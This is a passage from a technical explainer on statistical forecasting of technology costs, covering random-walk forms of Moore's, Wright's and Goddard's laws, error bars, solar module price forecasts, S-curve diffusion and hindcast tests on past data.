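To use the walk, a forecaster first estimates the drift as the average of the last m yearly changes in log cost. In that average, every cost in the middle of the window appears twice, once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels. Only the first and last costs remain:

estimated µ = [y(t) − y(t − m)]/m

If two products' costs both fall from $100 to $60 in five years, they have the same estimated drift, ln(0.6)/5, or −0.102 per year. The costs in between affect only the estimated volatility K, the standard deviation of the yearly changes in log cost. K is 0.008 for a product whose cost goes through $90, $81, $74 and $67, and 0.18 for one whose cost goes through $105, $98, $70 and $75.

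In a random walk with drift, every shock is permanent and independent of the others, so the total change over the window contains all the information about the drift. The drift estimate therefore uses only the first and last points. A fitted trend line uses every point because under its model each one is a separate measurement of the line.

The forecast τ years ahead is

forecast of y(t + τ) = y(t) + estimated µ × τ

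which extends the straight line between the two end points. Its weakness is that the latest cost counts twice, as the starting point and as one end of the slope. If the latest log cost is too high by 0.10 because of a measurement error or a passing shortage, the forecast is too high by 0.10 × (1 + τ/m). With a five-year window and a ten-year horizon, that is 0.30, or about 35%. With a 33-year window, it is 0.13, or about 14%.

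### The variance of the forecast error

Subtracting the forecast from what the walk actually does leaves two sources of error:

error = τ(µ − estimated µ) + the sum of the next τ shocks

Farmer and Lafond assume that the shocks are independent and normally distributed with variance K². Variances of independent quantities add up, so the sum of τ future shocks has variance K²τ. The estimated drift is an average of m changes, so it has variance K²/m. An error in the drift applies again in every year of the forecast, which multiplies it by τ and its variance by τ². The past shocks that distort the drift estimate are separate from the future ones, so the two parts add:

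variance of the error = K²(τ + τ²/m)

The first term would remain even if the forecaster knew the drift exactly. The second comes from estimating the drift, and it is larger than the first when the horizon is longer than the window. The table gives the standard deviation of the forecast error as a multiple of K.

| Horizon | Drift known exactly | 33 past changes | 5 past changes |
|---|---|---|---|
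| 1 year | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 5 years | 2.2 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| 10 years | 3.2 | 3.6 | 5.5 |
| 20 years | 4.5 | 5.7 | 10.0 |

The squared term predates its use in technology forecasting. Sampson (1991), in *The Effect of Parameter Uncertainty on Forecast Variances and Confidence Intervals*, found that once a forecaster has to estimate the parameters, the forecast variance eventually grows with the square of the horizon for trend lines as well as random walks. Over practical horizons, the errors still differ greatly. With 33 years of data and a 17-year horizon, the standard error is about 1.2 times one year's typical deviation under a trend line and about 5.1 times one year's typical shock under a random walk.

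### Putting transistors and milk on one scale

The forecaster also has to estimate the volatility K in the formula. Farmer and Lafond divide each forecast error by this estimate and by the square root of τ + τ²/m. The result would follow the standard normal distribution if K were known exactly, but because K is estimated from m changes, it follows a Student t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom, which has fatter tails.

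The fatter tails allow for the chance that the years used to estimate volatility were unusually calm. The first product in the example above had an estimated volatility of 0.008, and a forecaster who treated that figure as exact would be far too confident if the five smooth years were luck. With m = 5, a 95% interval extends 2.78 estimated standard deviations on each side of the forecast, compared with 1.96 for a normal distribution. The average squared error, measured in units of the estimated variance, is larger by a factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3), which is 2 for m = 5 and 1.07 for m = 33. The factor is infinite for m = 3, so the method needs at least four yearly changes.

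The t distribution depends only on m, not on the drift, volatility or horizon, so rescaled errors from different technologies and horizons should follow the same curve. Suppose a one-year forecast misses by 0.24 in log terms, or about 27%. This is an ordinary miss for transistors, whose costs have a volatility of 0.24, but it is twelve times the usual yearly shock for milk, which has a volatility of 0.02.

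Pooling lets a forecaster check the error bars for one technology against the record of dozens of others. A single series of 15 points is too short for such a check. Pooling also requires all technologies to follow the same kind of random process and differ only in drift and volatility, which Farmer and Lafond call "a bold assumption". The other technologies affect how much to trust the error bars for solar modules or transistors, but not the central forecast.

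### Shocks that carry over

The simple walk treats each year's shock as unrelated to the last. Since the data suggest that they are positively related, Farmer and Lafond extended the model:

y(t) − y(t − 1) = µ + v(t) + θv(t − 1)

Here v(t) is a new random shock with variance σ², and θ is the share of it that recurs the following year. This is an integrated moving average model, or IMA(1,1). With θ = 0.63, a shock of +0.20 raises log cost by 0.20 in the year it arrives and by another 0.126 the year after, so log cost stays 0.326 higher permanently.

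Part of the carry-over may arise because many of the cost figures are yearly averages. Averaging a pure random walk over each year gives successive yearly changes a correlation of about 0.25. This corresponds to θ = 0.27, so averaging would explain less than half of the value that Farmer and Lafond use.

They keep the simple forecast, the latest log cost plus τ times the average change, and alter only its error bars. The variance of a yearly change is now K² = (1 + θ²)σ², and the variance of the forecast error becomes

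K² × A*/(1 + θ²)

A* = −2θ + [1 + 2θ(m − 1)/m + θ²] × (τ + τ²/m)

When θ = 0, this reduces to the earlier formula. When m is large, the term in square brackets is close to (1 + θ)² because almost every shock counts 1 + θ times. The −2θ is a small correction for the ends of the forecast period, where, for example, the last shock has not yet had its second effect.

With positive θ, the variance one year ahead barely changes, because K is calculated from yearly changes that already include the carry-over. Over longer horizons the variance grows faster than it would with independent shocks, which tend to offset each other, because each shock partly recurs the next year and pushes the cost in the same direction again. In the long run, the variance is larger than with independent shocks by a factor of (1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²). For θ = 0.63 this is 1.9, so the error bars are about 38% wider.

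Ideally each technology would have its own θ, as it has its own drift and volatility, and Farmer and Lafond would be surprised if the true values did not differ. But a dozen or so yearly changes are too few to estimate θ, and for eight of the 53 technologies the estimate was +1 or −1, which suggests that the estimation had failed. Using one value for all the technologies gives better forecasts than using 53 estimates that are mostly noise, even if that value is slightly wrong for each. Farmer and Lafond therefore use 0.63, which best reproduced the size of the errors in forecasts of past costs.

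Because of that choice, θ reflects more than how shocks carry over. Anything else that makes real forecasts miss by more than the simple walk implies, such as an occasional change in a technology's drift, also raises θ. Lafond and colleagues say they include the moving-average term partly to make the theoretical errors as large as the observed ones.

### Solar module prices in 2030

Farmer and Lafond's main example is a forecast of solar module prices made from 2013, when a watt of capacity cost $0.82. They use all 33 yearly changes in their series, which give µ = −0.10 and K = 0.15. The year 2030 is 17 years ahead, so the central forecast is

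$0.82 × e^(−0.10 × 17) = $0.15 per watt

in 2013 dollars. The error bars take three more steps:

τ + τ²/m = 17 + 289/33 = 25.8

A* = −1.26 + 2.62 × 25.8 = 66.2

variance = 0.15² × 66.2/1.40 = 1.07

The square root of the variance gives a standard deviation of 1.03 for the log price. For modules to cost as much in 2030 as in 2013, the log price would have to end up 1.7, or 1.65 standard deviations, above the central forecast. The chance of exceeding that is 5% under a normal distribution and about 5.5% under the t distribution. The difference is small because 33 changes are enough to estimate the volatility fairly well.

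Setting θ to zero leaves the central forecast alone and narrows everything around it.

| Forecast for 2030, in 2013 dollars per watt | θ = 0.63 | θ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Median price | $0.15 | $0.15 |
| Standard deviation of log price | 1.03 | 0.76 |
| Range of one standard deviation | $0.05 to $0.42 | $0.07 to $0.32 |
| Range of two standard deviations | $0.02 to $1.18 | $0.03 to $0.69 |
| Chance of a price below $0.30 | 75% | 82% |
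| Chance of a price above $0.82 | 5% | 1.3% |

In most of the forecasts, the price will probably fall a lot, but a planner worried about the worst case would care about the last row, where the carry-over makes the bad outcome four times as likely. Uncertainty about the drift accounts for about a third of the variance in both columns, and volatility also matters a great deal. Farmer and Lafond attribute the fairly wide range partly to the early 2000s, when module prices moved far from their trend.

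The central figure of $0.15 is a median, so under the model the price is as likely to be above it as below it. The distribution is symmetric for the log price but skewed for the price itself. Raising the log price by one standard deviation adds $0.27 to the price, while lowering it by one standard deviation subtracts less than $0.10. The mean price is therefore higher than the median, at about $0.26 with θ = 0.63 and $0.20 with θ = 0.

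Farmer and Lafond forecast the median price because it doesn't depend on the estimated variance. Over long horizons, a few scenarios in which solar modules become extremely expensive dominate the average, because the forecast variance due to uncertainty about the drift grows with the square of the horizon. With the figures above, the average price would fall for about 62 years and then rise without limit, while the median would keep falling by 9.5% a year.

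The same arithmetic gives the odds that one technology will become cheaper than another. Farmer and Lafond imagine a rival that costs a third as much as solar modules in 2013 and, like coal, shows no trend. At a drift of −0.10, the median solar cost reaches the rival's after about 11 years, in 2024, when the odds are even. By 2030, the chance that solar is cheaper is 72% if the rival's cost never moves, and 66% if it is as volatile as solar's. Making the rival more volatile does not change the crossing date, but it keeps the odds closer to even. The calculation assumes that shocks to the two technologies are independent, which may not be true if, for instance, both depend on the price of energy.

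### Faster improvement, larger swings

Across their technologies, Farmer and Lafond found that volatility rises with the speed of improvement. A straight-line fit gives

K = 0.02 + 0.76 × (−µ)

and accounts for 87% of the variation in K. A technology whose log cost falls by 0.10 a year would typically have a volatility of about 0.10, and one that falls by 0.50 a year a volatility of 0.40. They knew of no reason to expect this in advance. One possibility they raise is a trade-off between risk and return in technological investment. Another is that rapid improvement magnifies fluctuations.

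Fast-improving technologies therefore have wider error bars, but they are less likely to get more expensive. If the fitted line holds, the chance that cost rises in any given year is about 11% for a technology with a drift of −0.50, 15% for one with −0.10 and 28% for one with −0.02. The swings grow with the size of the drift, but not quite in proportion, because of the constant 0.02, which matters most for the slowest technologies.

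Some of the pattern may come from how the technologies were selected, because Farmer and Lafond's significance test tends to exclude those with slow progress and large swings. American maize, with a drift of −0.02 and a volatility of 0.17, is an example. Including more technologies like it would weaken the pattern.

Even among the technologies Farmer and Lafond kept, some lie well away from the line. The line implies a volatility of 0.40 for transistors, but the measured value is 0.24. For solar modules it implies about 0.10, but the measured value is 0.15. If they had used the line's value for solar, they would have estimated the chance of a higher price in 2030 at about 0.5% instead of 5%.

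## Wright's law and Goddard's law as random walks

In the random-walk version of Moore's law, the expected change in log cost is the same every year. Wright's law ties that change to experience from production, so cost should fall quickly in years when experience grows quickly and barely at all when manufacturers make little. Lafond and colleagues wrote this as a random walk so that experience curves could also give forecasts with error bars.

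### A regression on yearly changes

Wright's law in its usual form is y(t) = b + ωx(t). Subtracting last year's equation from this year's removes the constant b, and adding a random shock gives

y(t) − y(t − 1) = ω[x(t) − x(t − 1)] + η(t)

The shocks η(t) are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation ση. They add up over time, as in the Moore model.

To estimate ω, write Y for a yearly change in log cost and X for the same year's change in log experience. The least-squares estimate over m yearly changes is

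estimated ω = (sum of XY)/(sum of X²)

This is an average of the yearly ratios Y/X in which each year's weight is X². Here is an invented example with five changes.

| Year | Change in log experience, X | Change in log cost, Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | −0.06 |
| 2 | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 3 | 0.40 | −0.13 |
| 4 | 0.30 | −0.08 |
| 5 | 0.10 | −0.05 |

The sum of XY is −0.088 and the sum of X² is 0.28, so ω is −0.31, a learning rate of 20%. Year 3 has sixteen times the weight of year 1 because experience grew four times as fast in year 3. The remaining noise has a standard deviation of 0.021, about half the volatility of the cost changes (0.044). If experience had grown by the same amount r every year, all the weights would be equal and the estimate of ω would be the average cost change divided by r. Only the first and last costs would then matter, as they do for the drift in Moore's law.

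The regression omits the intercept, which would be Moore's drift. This assumes that experience is the only systematic source of progress, so any progress due to time alone is counted in ω, which is the bias Nordhaus warned about. Lafond and colleagues accept this bias because fitting more than one parameter to short series usually makes forecasts worse.

### Production before the records begin

Cumulative production includes units made before records began. Lafond and colleagues estimate these by assuming that production had always grown at its average rate over the recorded years. Cumulative production at the start of the record is then the first year's output divided by that growth rate (q/G). Each later year's total is the previous total plus the previous year's output, so production affects cost with a one-year lag.

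The size of this correction depends on how fast output grew. If a ten-year record starts at 100 units a year and output grows by 5% annually, the estimated prior experience is 2,000 units. If log cost also falls by 0.02 a year, the regression with the correction gives ω = −0.41, a learning rate of 25%. Without the correction, only recorded units count, so measured experience more than doubles in the first year and the regression gives ω = −0.05, a learning rate of about 3.5%.

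For solar modules, the correction is less than one megawatt and hardly matters. Milk output grew by only 0.8% a year, so the method assumes about 125 years of earlier output, which explains much of milk's implausible exponent of −2.59. Lafond and colleagues still apply the correction to every product, but acknowledge that it is largely untested. They had to drop electric ranges because production hadn't grown, so the formula would have divided by zero.

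### Changes or levels

Most earlier studies fitted a line to the levels of log cost and log experience. Lafond and colleagues ran three checks on whether this method was sound.

The first concerns false relationships, since two unrelated series that both trend over time can appear closely linked in a regression. The Durbin–Watson statistic is near 2 when errors in successive years are unrelated and near 0 when they carry over strongly. A value lower than the share of variance that the regression explains is a common warning sign, and about half of the technologies showed it. Lafond and colleagues also compared the leftover noise in the two versions and found that it was generally larger in levels. They generally found no evidence that cost tended to return to the fitted experience curve after a deviation.

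That last result only weakly supports the random walk, because the test assumes at the outset that cost does not return to its trend, and short series rarely give enough evidence to reject that assumption. Lafond and colleagues also chose the random walk for practical reasons. They wanted one model for every technology, a formula for its forecast errors, and parameters they could estimate from five yearly changes.

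Working with changes can still produce a false relationship, as they acknowledge. The regression has no intercept and experience usually grows smoothly, so almost any falling cost paired with almost any growing quantity will produce a negative ω. Replacing cumulative production with the number of patents or the world's population would still give an exponent.

### The error bars

The forecast τ years ahead starts from the latest cost and adds the estimated effect of future experience:

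forecast of y(t + τ) = y(t) + estimated ω × [x(t + τ) − x(t)]

It misses for two reasons: future shocks, and the error in ω, which the growth of experience over the forecast period multiplies. If the forecaster knows future production, the variance of the error is

ση² × [τ + (future growth in log experience)²/(sum of squared past yearly growth)]

| Source of error | Moore's law | Wright's law |
|---|---|---|
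| Future shocks | K²τ | ση²τ |
| Estimated trend | K²τ²/m | ση² × (future growth)²/(sum of X²) |

Shocks accumulate the same way in both models, but the Moore version uses the full volatility of cost, K, while the Wright version uses only ση, the part that experience doesn't account for.

The estimation errors differ more. When experience has always grown by r a year and continues to do so, future growth is rτ and the sum of X² is mr², so the ratio is τ²/m, exactly as in Moore's law. In general, Lafond and colleagues show that the Wright version multiplies τ²/m by

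(future r)²/[(past r)² + σx²]

where σx is the volatility of experience, meaning the standard deviation of its yearly growth. If experience grows twice as fast in future as in the past, this part of the variance quadruples. If production slows sharply, it nearly disappears, since an error in ω does little harm when experience barely changes. The shocks keep accumulating regardless.

A larger σx lowers the variance because irregular growth gives a better measurement of ω. Suppose that log experience grows by 1.5 over five years in each of two industries. In one it grows by 0.3 every year, and in the other it doesn't grow for three years, then grows by 0.5 and 1.0. With ση at 0.15, the standard error of ω is 0.22 in the steady industry and 0.13 in the irregular one. If the true exponent is −0.4, experience lowers log cost by 0.40 in the year of fastest growth, well above the typical shock of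 0.15, but by only 0.12 in each year of steady growth.

For solar modules, past growth in experience of 0.318 with a volatility of 0.133 reduces the estimation part of the variance by 15%. The reduction is 4% for transistors, 47% for wind turbines and 64% for primary magnesium, whose output fluctuated sharply. For many of the chemicals, experience grew so evenly that the reduction is negligible.

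Lafond and colleagues also let a fraction ρ of each shock recur the next year, as in the Moore model. They set ρ to 0.19 for every technology, the average of the individual estimates after discarding nine that were close to +1 or −1. This widens the long-run error bars by 17%, by the same formula as for θ. Choosing ρ to match the observed forecast errors would have given about 0.4, but that value changed with the lengths of the estimation window and the forecast, which they take as a sign that the model is not quite right. Farmer and Lafond got 0.63 for Moore's law by matching forecast errors, whereas averaging individual estimates gives 0.23. Most of the gap between the two laws' published values therefore comes from the difference in method.

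### Why the two laws give nearly the same forecast

Lafond and colleagues forecast solar module prices with Wright's law and Moore's law, assuming that experience would keep growing at its past rate. The forecast log price falls by 0.1209 a year under Wright's law and 0.1213 under Moore's. Under both, the median price after ten years is 30% of its starting level, and the 95% range runs from about a third to about three times the median. The range is slightly narrower for Wright's law because its noise has a smaller standard deviation (ση = 0.145, against K = 0.153 for Moore's law).

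Sahal's identity accounts for the match when growth is perfectly steady. Real output growth is far from steady, but cumulative output (experience) grows more smoothly. With solar module output growing by 37% a year, about 27% of all modules ever made are from the latest year. A jump in output therefore raises experience growth by only about a quarter as much that year, and the rest of the effect follows gradually over later years.

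The mathematics is short if log output follows a random walk with drift g and volatility σq. Let d be the gap between this year's growth in log experience and its average, and a this year's shock to output. For small shocks,

d(t) = e^−g × d(t − 1) + (1 − e^−g) × a(t)

The variance of d settles where the fluctuations that die out each year equal the new ones:

σx² = σq² × (1 − e^−g)²/(1 − e^−2g) = σq² × tanh(g/2)

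Here tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, which lies between 0 and 1 when g is positive. For yearly growth G, tanh(g/2) equals G/(2 + G), so for growth of 37% it is 0.37/2.37, or about 0.16. Slower growth means more smoothing, because each year's output is a smaller part of the total.

Lafond and colleagues obtained this result with an approximation that holds for small volatility. Zadourian and Klümper (2017), in *Exact probability distribution function for the volatility of cumulative production*, rederived it differently, by tracking cumulative production measured in years of current output. They also computed the full distribution numerically for any type of shock. The formula matches the numerical results when σq is small, but is too low at intermediate values and too high at large ones.

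The next table applies the formula to Lafond and colleagues' estimates.

| Technology | Volatility of output σq | Predicted σx | Measured σx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar modules | 0.202 | 0.080 | 0.133 |
| Transistors | 0.157 | 0.084 | 0.122 |
| Hard disk drives | 0.307 | 0.164 | 0.128 |
| Wind turbines | 0.570 | 0.233 | 0.337 |
| Sodium | 0.081 | 0.007 | 0.001 |

The formula correctly predicts that experience is always much smoother than output, but for solar modules it underestimates the volatility of experience by 40%. Solar's output volatility is modest, so the approximation for small shocks probably explains little of that shortfall. More likely, the formula falls short because it assumes unrelated shocks, whereas a boom in solar demand may last for several years, and summing output doesn't smooth long booms as it does isolated jumps. A correlation of about 0.64 between one year's output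 growth and the next would close the gap. For sodium, the formula overestimates the volatility, because output grew by 1.3% a year, so fluctuations in experience take decades to build up, and the record covers only 16 years.

Even at its measured value, solar's σx is too small to matter much. If cost changes are the sum of an experience effect and independent noise, their variances add:

K² ≈ ω²σx² + ση²

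For solar modules this is 0.38² × 0.133² + 0.145², or 0.0026 + 0.0210. The square root is 0.154, close to the measured K of 0.153. Irregular growth in experience accounts for about 11% of the variance in yearly cost changes. A forecaster who knew every future year's production exactly would still face the other 89%, so Wright's law can't outperform Moore's by much on data like these.

Hard disk drives don't fit this equation at all. The noise left by Wright's law, 0.364, is larger than K, 0.314, so a constant yearly fall described their cost better than experience did.

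### Goddard's law by analogy

Goddard's law takes the same form, with annual production as the driver:

y(t) − y(t − 1) = γ[log q(t) − log q(t − 1)] + ζ(t)

where ζ(t) is a random shock. Nagy and colleagues tested Goddard's law on levels of cost and output. The wartime regressions used yearly or monthly changes, but with output as one variable among several, and made no forecasts. There appears to be no published test of Goddard's law as a random walk that forecasts with error bars, so what follows is by analogy with Wright's law.

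The error variance has the same form as before, with growth in output replacing growth in experience. Because output is more volatile than experience, γ should be easier to estimate than ω. For solar modules, the estimation part of the variance would be 29% smaller under Goddard's law than under Moore's law, and 15% smaller under Wright's law than under Moore's law.

This volatility allows a simple check of Goddard's law. If the law explains the long-run fall in cost, γ must be close to µ/g. Swings in output would then cause swings in cost with a standard deviation of (µ/g) × σq, ignoring the sign. Independent shocks could only add to these swings, so the measured K should be at least that large. The table compares the two using Lafond and colleagues' estimates, and the last column does the same for Wright's law with µ/r and σx.

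| Technology | Measured K | Swings implied by Goddard's law | Swings implied by Wright's law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar modules | 0.153 | 0.078 | 0.051 |
| Wind turbines | 0.047 | 0.064 | 0.036 |
| Primary magnesium | 0.089 | 0.146 | 0.041 |
| Titanium sponge | 0.099 | 0.262 | 0.081 |
| Black-and-white televisions | 0.072 | 0.235 | 0.043 |
| Laser diodes | 0.202 | 0.341 | 0.225 |

Solar modules pass the check under both laws. For the other five technologies, Goddard's law implies larger swings in cost than occurred, more than three times the actual size for televisions. Wright's law fails only for laser diodes, and narrowly. The check is informative because these technologies were picked for their volatile output, but it is rough. A surge in demand may push prices up while larger volumes push costs down, and the two effects would partly cancel. A smaller γ would also fit the yearly swings,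 but then economies of scale could not explain most of the long-run decline. The result agrees with the wartime evidence that short-term changes in output have little effect on cost.

### Forecasting production

Using Wright's or Goddard's law to forecast for a particular date also requires a forecast of production. In their tests, Lafond and colleagues instead use the production that actually followed. This is common practice, but it leaves out one source of error that a real forecaster would face.

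The simplest assumption is that production keeps growing at its past rate. Adding production data to the Moore's law forecast then only narrows its error bars slightly, and the narrower bars are too narrow because they leave out the uncertainty in future production.

Treating log output as a random walk restores that uncertainty. The next table shows the result for a ten-year solar forecast based on 40 past changes, with no carry-over of shocks.

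| Part of the variance of log cost | Wright's law with a random walk in output | Moore's law |
|---|---|---|
| Shocks to cost | 0.210 | 0.234 |
| Estimated ω or µ | 0.045 | 0.059 |
| Shocks to output | 0.035 | already counted |
| Estimated growth of output | 0.008 | already counted |
| Total | 0.298 | 0.293 |

The totals are almost equal. Swings in output affected past costs, so the error bars for Moore's law include their effect without any production data. The calculation treats shocks to output and cost as independent. But a fall in price probably raises demand, which would speed up later cost declines under Wright's law and widen the range.

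Neither assumption allows for a market that fills up. Most successful technologies follow an S-curve, in which growth is roughly exponential at first and then slows as the technology approaches a ceiling. Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026), in *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, a working paper from August 2026, studied 120 mature technologies ranging from canals to mobile phones. They found that one shape of S-curve fits nearly all of them. If L is the ceiling and Y the current level of use, the growth rate is

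k × [1 − (Y/L)^β]

where k is the initial growth rate. With β = 1 this is the logistic curve, the most familiar S-curve. The value that best fits the 120 technologies is about 2/3, which means that growth slows earlier. At a quarter of the ceiling, a technology on this curve grows at 60% of its initial rate, compared with 75% on a logistic curve, and at half the ceiling at 37% compared with 50%.

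Wagenvoort and colleagues tested the method by forecasting from past dates. Their central forecasts were typically within a factor of two of the outcome, even when made decades ahead from 5% of the eventual ceiling. An earlier version of the study, a chapter in Wagenvoort's doctoral thesis, *A brief exploration of S-curves* (2026), gives more detail. The method had smaller typical errors than the logistic curve at every horizon. The Gompertz curve, another common choice, did slightly better over short horizons, but its forecasts were systematically too low. The method's probability ranges were roughly right but somewhat too narrow at the upper end, so the researchers widened them.

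Two features of the tests make the method look more accurate than it is. All the technologies had reached at least 80% of their ceiling, so the sample includes none that stalled early. The researchers also based their starting assumptions about growth rates and volatility on the full histories, which a forecaster at the time could not have seen.

An S-curve forecast is least certain for a technology that is still growing exponentially, because the data contain little information about the ceiling. Standard fitting methods also tend to underestimate the ceiling, and Wagenvoort found that this bias can persist after 30% of the curve is visible. Solar power's growth is still almost indistinguishable from a noisy exponential, and the thesis estimates that it is at 0.3–14% of its eventual level. Wind power is probably much further along, at 12–63%. The August paper's 90% interval for solar in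 2050 is 18–290 petawatt-hours (PWh) a year, with a median of about 85, roughly all the useful energy the world consumes today. Its 90% interval for wind is 4–17 PWh. The thesis had given a range of 13–470 PWh for solar, so the upper end depends heavily on details of the method.

We can apply Wright's law to these figures. Solar supplied 1.9 PWh in 2024. We assume that cumulative production grows in proportion to annual supply and that ω = −0.38.

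| Solar supply in 2050 | Growth in experience from 2024 | Median module cost, as a share of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 18 PWh (low end of S-curve range) | 9 times | 43% |
| 85 PWh (median) | 45 times | 24% |
| 290 PWh (high end) | 150 times | 15% |
| 7,400 PWh (past growth continues) | 3,900 times | 4% |

The last row is also Moore's forecast. Under Wright's law, that forecast would require solar power to supply nearly ninety times the useful energy the world consumes today, so the two laws no longer agree at this horizon. Data from the exponential phase can't show whether costs would keep falling at the old rate after production growth slows, so the forecaster has to decide.

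Uncertainty about deployment still affects the cost forecast less than the shocks and the error in ω do. Going from the low to the high end of the S-curve range changes the median cost by a factor of about 2.9. If deployment followed the median path exactly, the shocks and the error in ω would give a 90% cost range spanning a factor of about 13. The exponent of −0.38 shrinks any error in production, so doubling experience lowers the cost by only 23%.

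The calculation in the table uses annual supply as a proxy for cumulative production, which ignores modules that wear out and need replacing. Tankwa (2026), in *Interpreting diffusion curves in sociotechnical transitions*, warns against treating cumulative stocks, annual additions and market shares as interchangeable, and against trusting curves fitted to technologies at an early stage. The distinction is especially important for Goddard's law. When the number of units in use follows an S-curve, yearly additions peak partway up and then fall until replacement demand takes over. While additions are falling, Wright's law predicts that cost will decline more slowly, but Goddard's law predicts that it will rise.

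### Fixing production in advance

Forecasters can also estimate costs along a chosen production path instead of predicting production. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) did this for solar power, wind power, batteries and electrolysers in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*. In the regression on yearly changes, they fixed ρ at 0.19 for every technology, as Lafond and colleagues had, because estimating a third parameter from such short series would have made the forecasts worse.

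Way and colleagues first defined three paths for the world's energy system up to 2070 by setting the growth rate of each technology. In the fast path, solar, wind and batteries grow for about another decade at rates somewhat below their historical averages, and electrolysers keep their current pace for two decades. Growth then slows along an S-curve to 2% a year, the assumed growth rate of energy demand. In the slow path, they roughly halve the initial growth rates of clean technologies. In the third, the energy system stays much as it is. They then simulated many possible cost histories for each path and added up the cost of the whole system.

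Other energy models usually let costs determine deployment and deployment determine costs, year by year. Way and colleagues avoided this loop because small errors can grow with each round. They also set no minimum cost, because they had found that solar costs repeatedly fell below the minimums other models assumed.

Because of this separation, deployment in their model never responds to cost. If solar power turned out to be expensive in one simulated future, the world would in practice build less of it and use something cheaper, but in the model construction continues at the planned rate. Way and colleagues acknowledge this drawback, which exaggerates the costs at the upper end of the range. The method also gives probabilities for the costs along each deployment path, but not for the paths themselves. That may be enough for a government that controls how much it buys. *Wright meets Markowitz*,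 a 2017 paper on dividing investment between technologies, uses the same kind of noisy experience curve and makes cumulative production depend on the investor's own choice, so the only uncertainty left in the model is about cost.

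## Testing the laws on past data

A formula that fits past costs closely may still forecast badly. Hindcasting tests this by making a forecast from a past date, using only the data available then, and comparing it with what followed. Farmer and Lafond prefer hindcasting to measures of fit because it follows the same steps as a real forecast, and because fitting a model to the noise in old data does not improve its hindcasts.

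### A hindcast on nine years of costs

Suppose a product has the following costs.

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | $100 | $92 | $80 | $76 | $66 | $60 | $54 | $63 | $57 |

The forecaster uses the random walk with drift and the last five yearly changes (m = 5). Five changes require six years of data, so the first forecasts are made in year 6. The estimated drift is then −0.102 and the volatility 0.038. Extending this drift from $60 gives forecasts for years 7, 8 and 9. The forecaster then moves to year 7, drops the oldest change, adds the newest and forecasts again.

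| Forecast made in | For year | Forecast | Actual | Log error | Rescaled error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 6 | 7 | $54.20 | $54 | 0.00 | −0.1 |
| Year 6 | 8 | $48.90 | $63 | +0.25 | +3.9 |
| Year 6 | 9 | $44.20 | $57 | +0.26 | +3.0 |
| Year 7 | 8 | $48.50 | $63 | +0.26 | +6.4 |
| Year 7 | 9 | $43.60 | $57 | +0.27 | +4.3 |
| Year 8 | 9 | $60.10 | $57 | −0.05 | −0.4 |

A positive error means the cost ended up higher than the forecast. The last column shows each error divided by its expected size at that horizon, calculated from the random-walk formula. If the model is right, 95% of these rescaled errors should lie between −2.78 and +2.78.

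Four of the six are outside that range, all because of the jump from $54 to $63 in year 8. Under the model, a jump of that size has a chance of roughly 1 in 300. The forecasts are not independent, since the same jump caused all four misses and the forecasts share much of the data behind them. Those made in years 6 and 7, for example, have four of their five yearly changes in common. If the forecasts were independent, the chance of four misses would be about 1 in 12,000, and we would reject the model.

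Farmer and Lafond account for the overlap by simulation. For each technology, they use the random-walk model with that technology's drift and volatility to generate an artificial cost series as long as the real one. They run the same hindcast on it, overlaps included, and record the errors. Repeating this thousands of times shows how large the errors would be if the model were true, and how much they would vary by chance. The real errors are evidence against the model only if they are unusual compared with the simulated ones. The simulations also correct for the inaccuracy of the error-bar formula when shocks carry over and the window is only five years long.

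### Six laws on 62 technologies

Nagy and colleagues ran the first large comparison. Besides Moore's, Wright's and Goddard's laws, they tested a version of Wright's law that leaves out the current year's production, and two combined laws. One combination, which Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen had proposed, uses both annual production and earlier cumulative production:

y(t) = b + γ log q(t) + ω log(production before year t)

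The other, from Nordhaus, uses both time and experience:

y(t) = b + µt + ωx(t)

They fitted every law as a trend line to all the data before the forecast date, because people had traditionally used the laws that way and the errors were more stable. The nine-year example shows the disadvantage. A line through the first eight years forecasts $50 for year 9, while the random walk forecasts $60, closer to the actual $57.

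After Nagy and colleagues dropped Nordhaus's law, the comparison gave 37,745 forecast errors, or about 7,500 for each of the five remaining laws. To summarise them, they took the square root of the size of each error in base-10 logarithms, because this root error grows roughly in a straight line with the forecast horizon. For every law, the line starts between 0.16 and 0.19 and rises by 0.024 to 0.028 a year.

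The reported growth of about 2.5% a year is in the square root of the error, though it is easy to misread as the error in the cost itself. The root error starts at 0.175 and rises by 0.025 a year, and squaring it gives the ordinary error.

| Horizon | Root error | Typical ratio between forecast and actual cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.20 | 1.1 |
| 5 years | 0.30 | 1.2 |
| 10 years | 0.43 | 1.5 |
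| 20 years | 0.68 | 2.9 |

Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. Errors grew faster with the forecast horizon for Moore's law than for Wright's, a difference of borderline significance. Goddard's law started with significantly larger errors than any other law, so it did worse at short horizons. The law combining annual and cumulative production did worse at long horizons.

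These differences are small. Even if we pair the lowest starting value with the lowest slope, and the highest with the highest, the typical ten-year error only ranges from a factor of 1.4 to a factor of 1.7. The differences between technologies were about ten times as large as those between laws. Beer, sodium, refined cane sugar and aluminium were among the easiest to forecast under any of the laws.

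Nagy and colleagues conclude from Goddard's poor short-horizon forecasts that cumulative production carries information that annual production lacks, which suggests a learning effect. They also take the law's respectable overall performance as a sign that economies of scale matter. This second conclusion is weak because all three laws give the same forecast when production grows steadily, so Goddard's law would do respectably even if scale had no effect. Its poor short-horizon forecasts fit the evidence that costs don't follow yearly swings in output as closely as the law requires.

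The hindcasts also gave Wright's and Goddard's laws an advantage over Moore's law by supplying actual future production levels, which Moore's law does not use, so Wright's law had this advantage when it narrowly won.

### Why the combined laws did worse

Nagy and colleagues dropped Nordhaus's law because its forecasts had large and inconsistent errors. A law that fits past data well can still forecast this badly. For example, if log cost has fallen by 0.10 a year while log experience has grown by 0.30 a year, many combinations of a time effect and an experience effect fit the record equally well.

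| Time effect µ | Wright's exponent ω | Past yearly change in log cost | Forecast if growth in experience slows to 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.10 | 0 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
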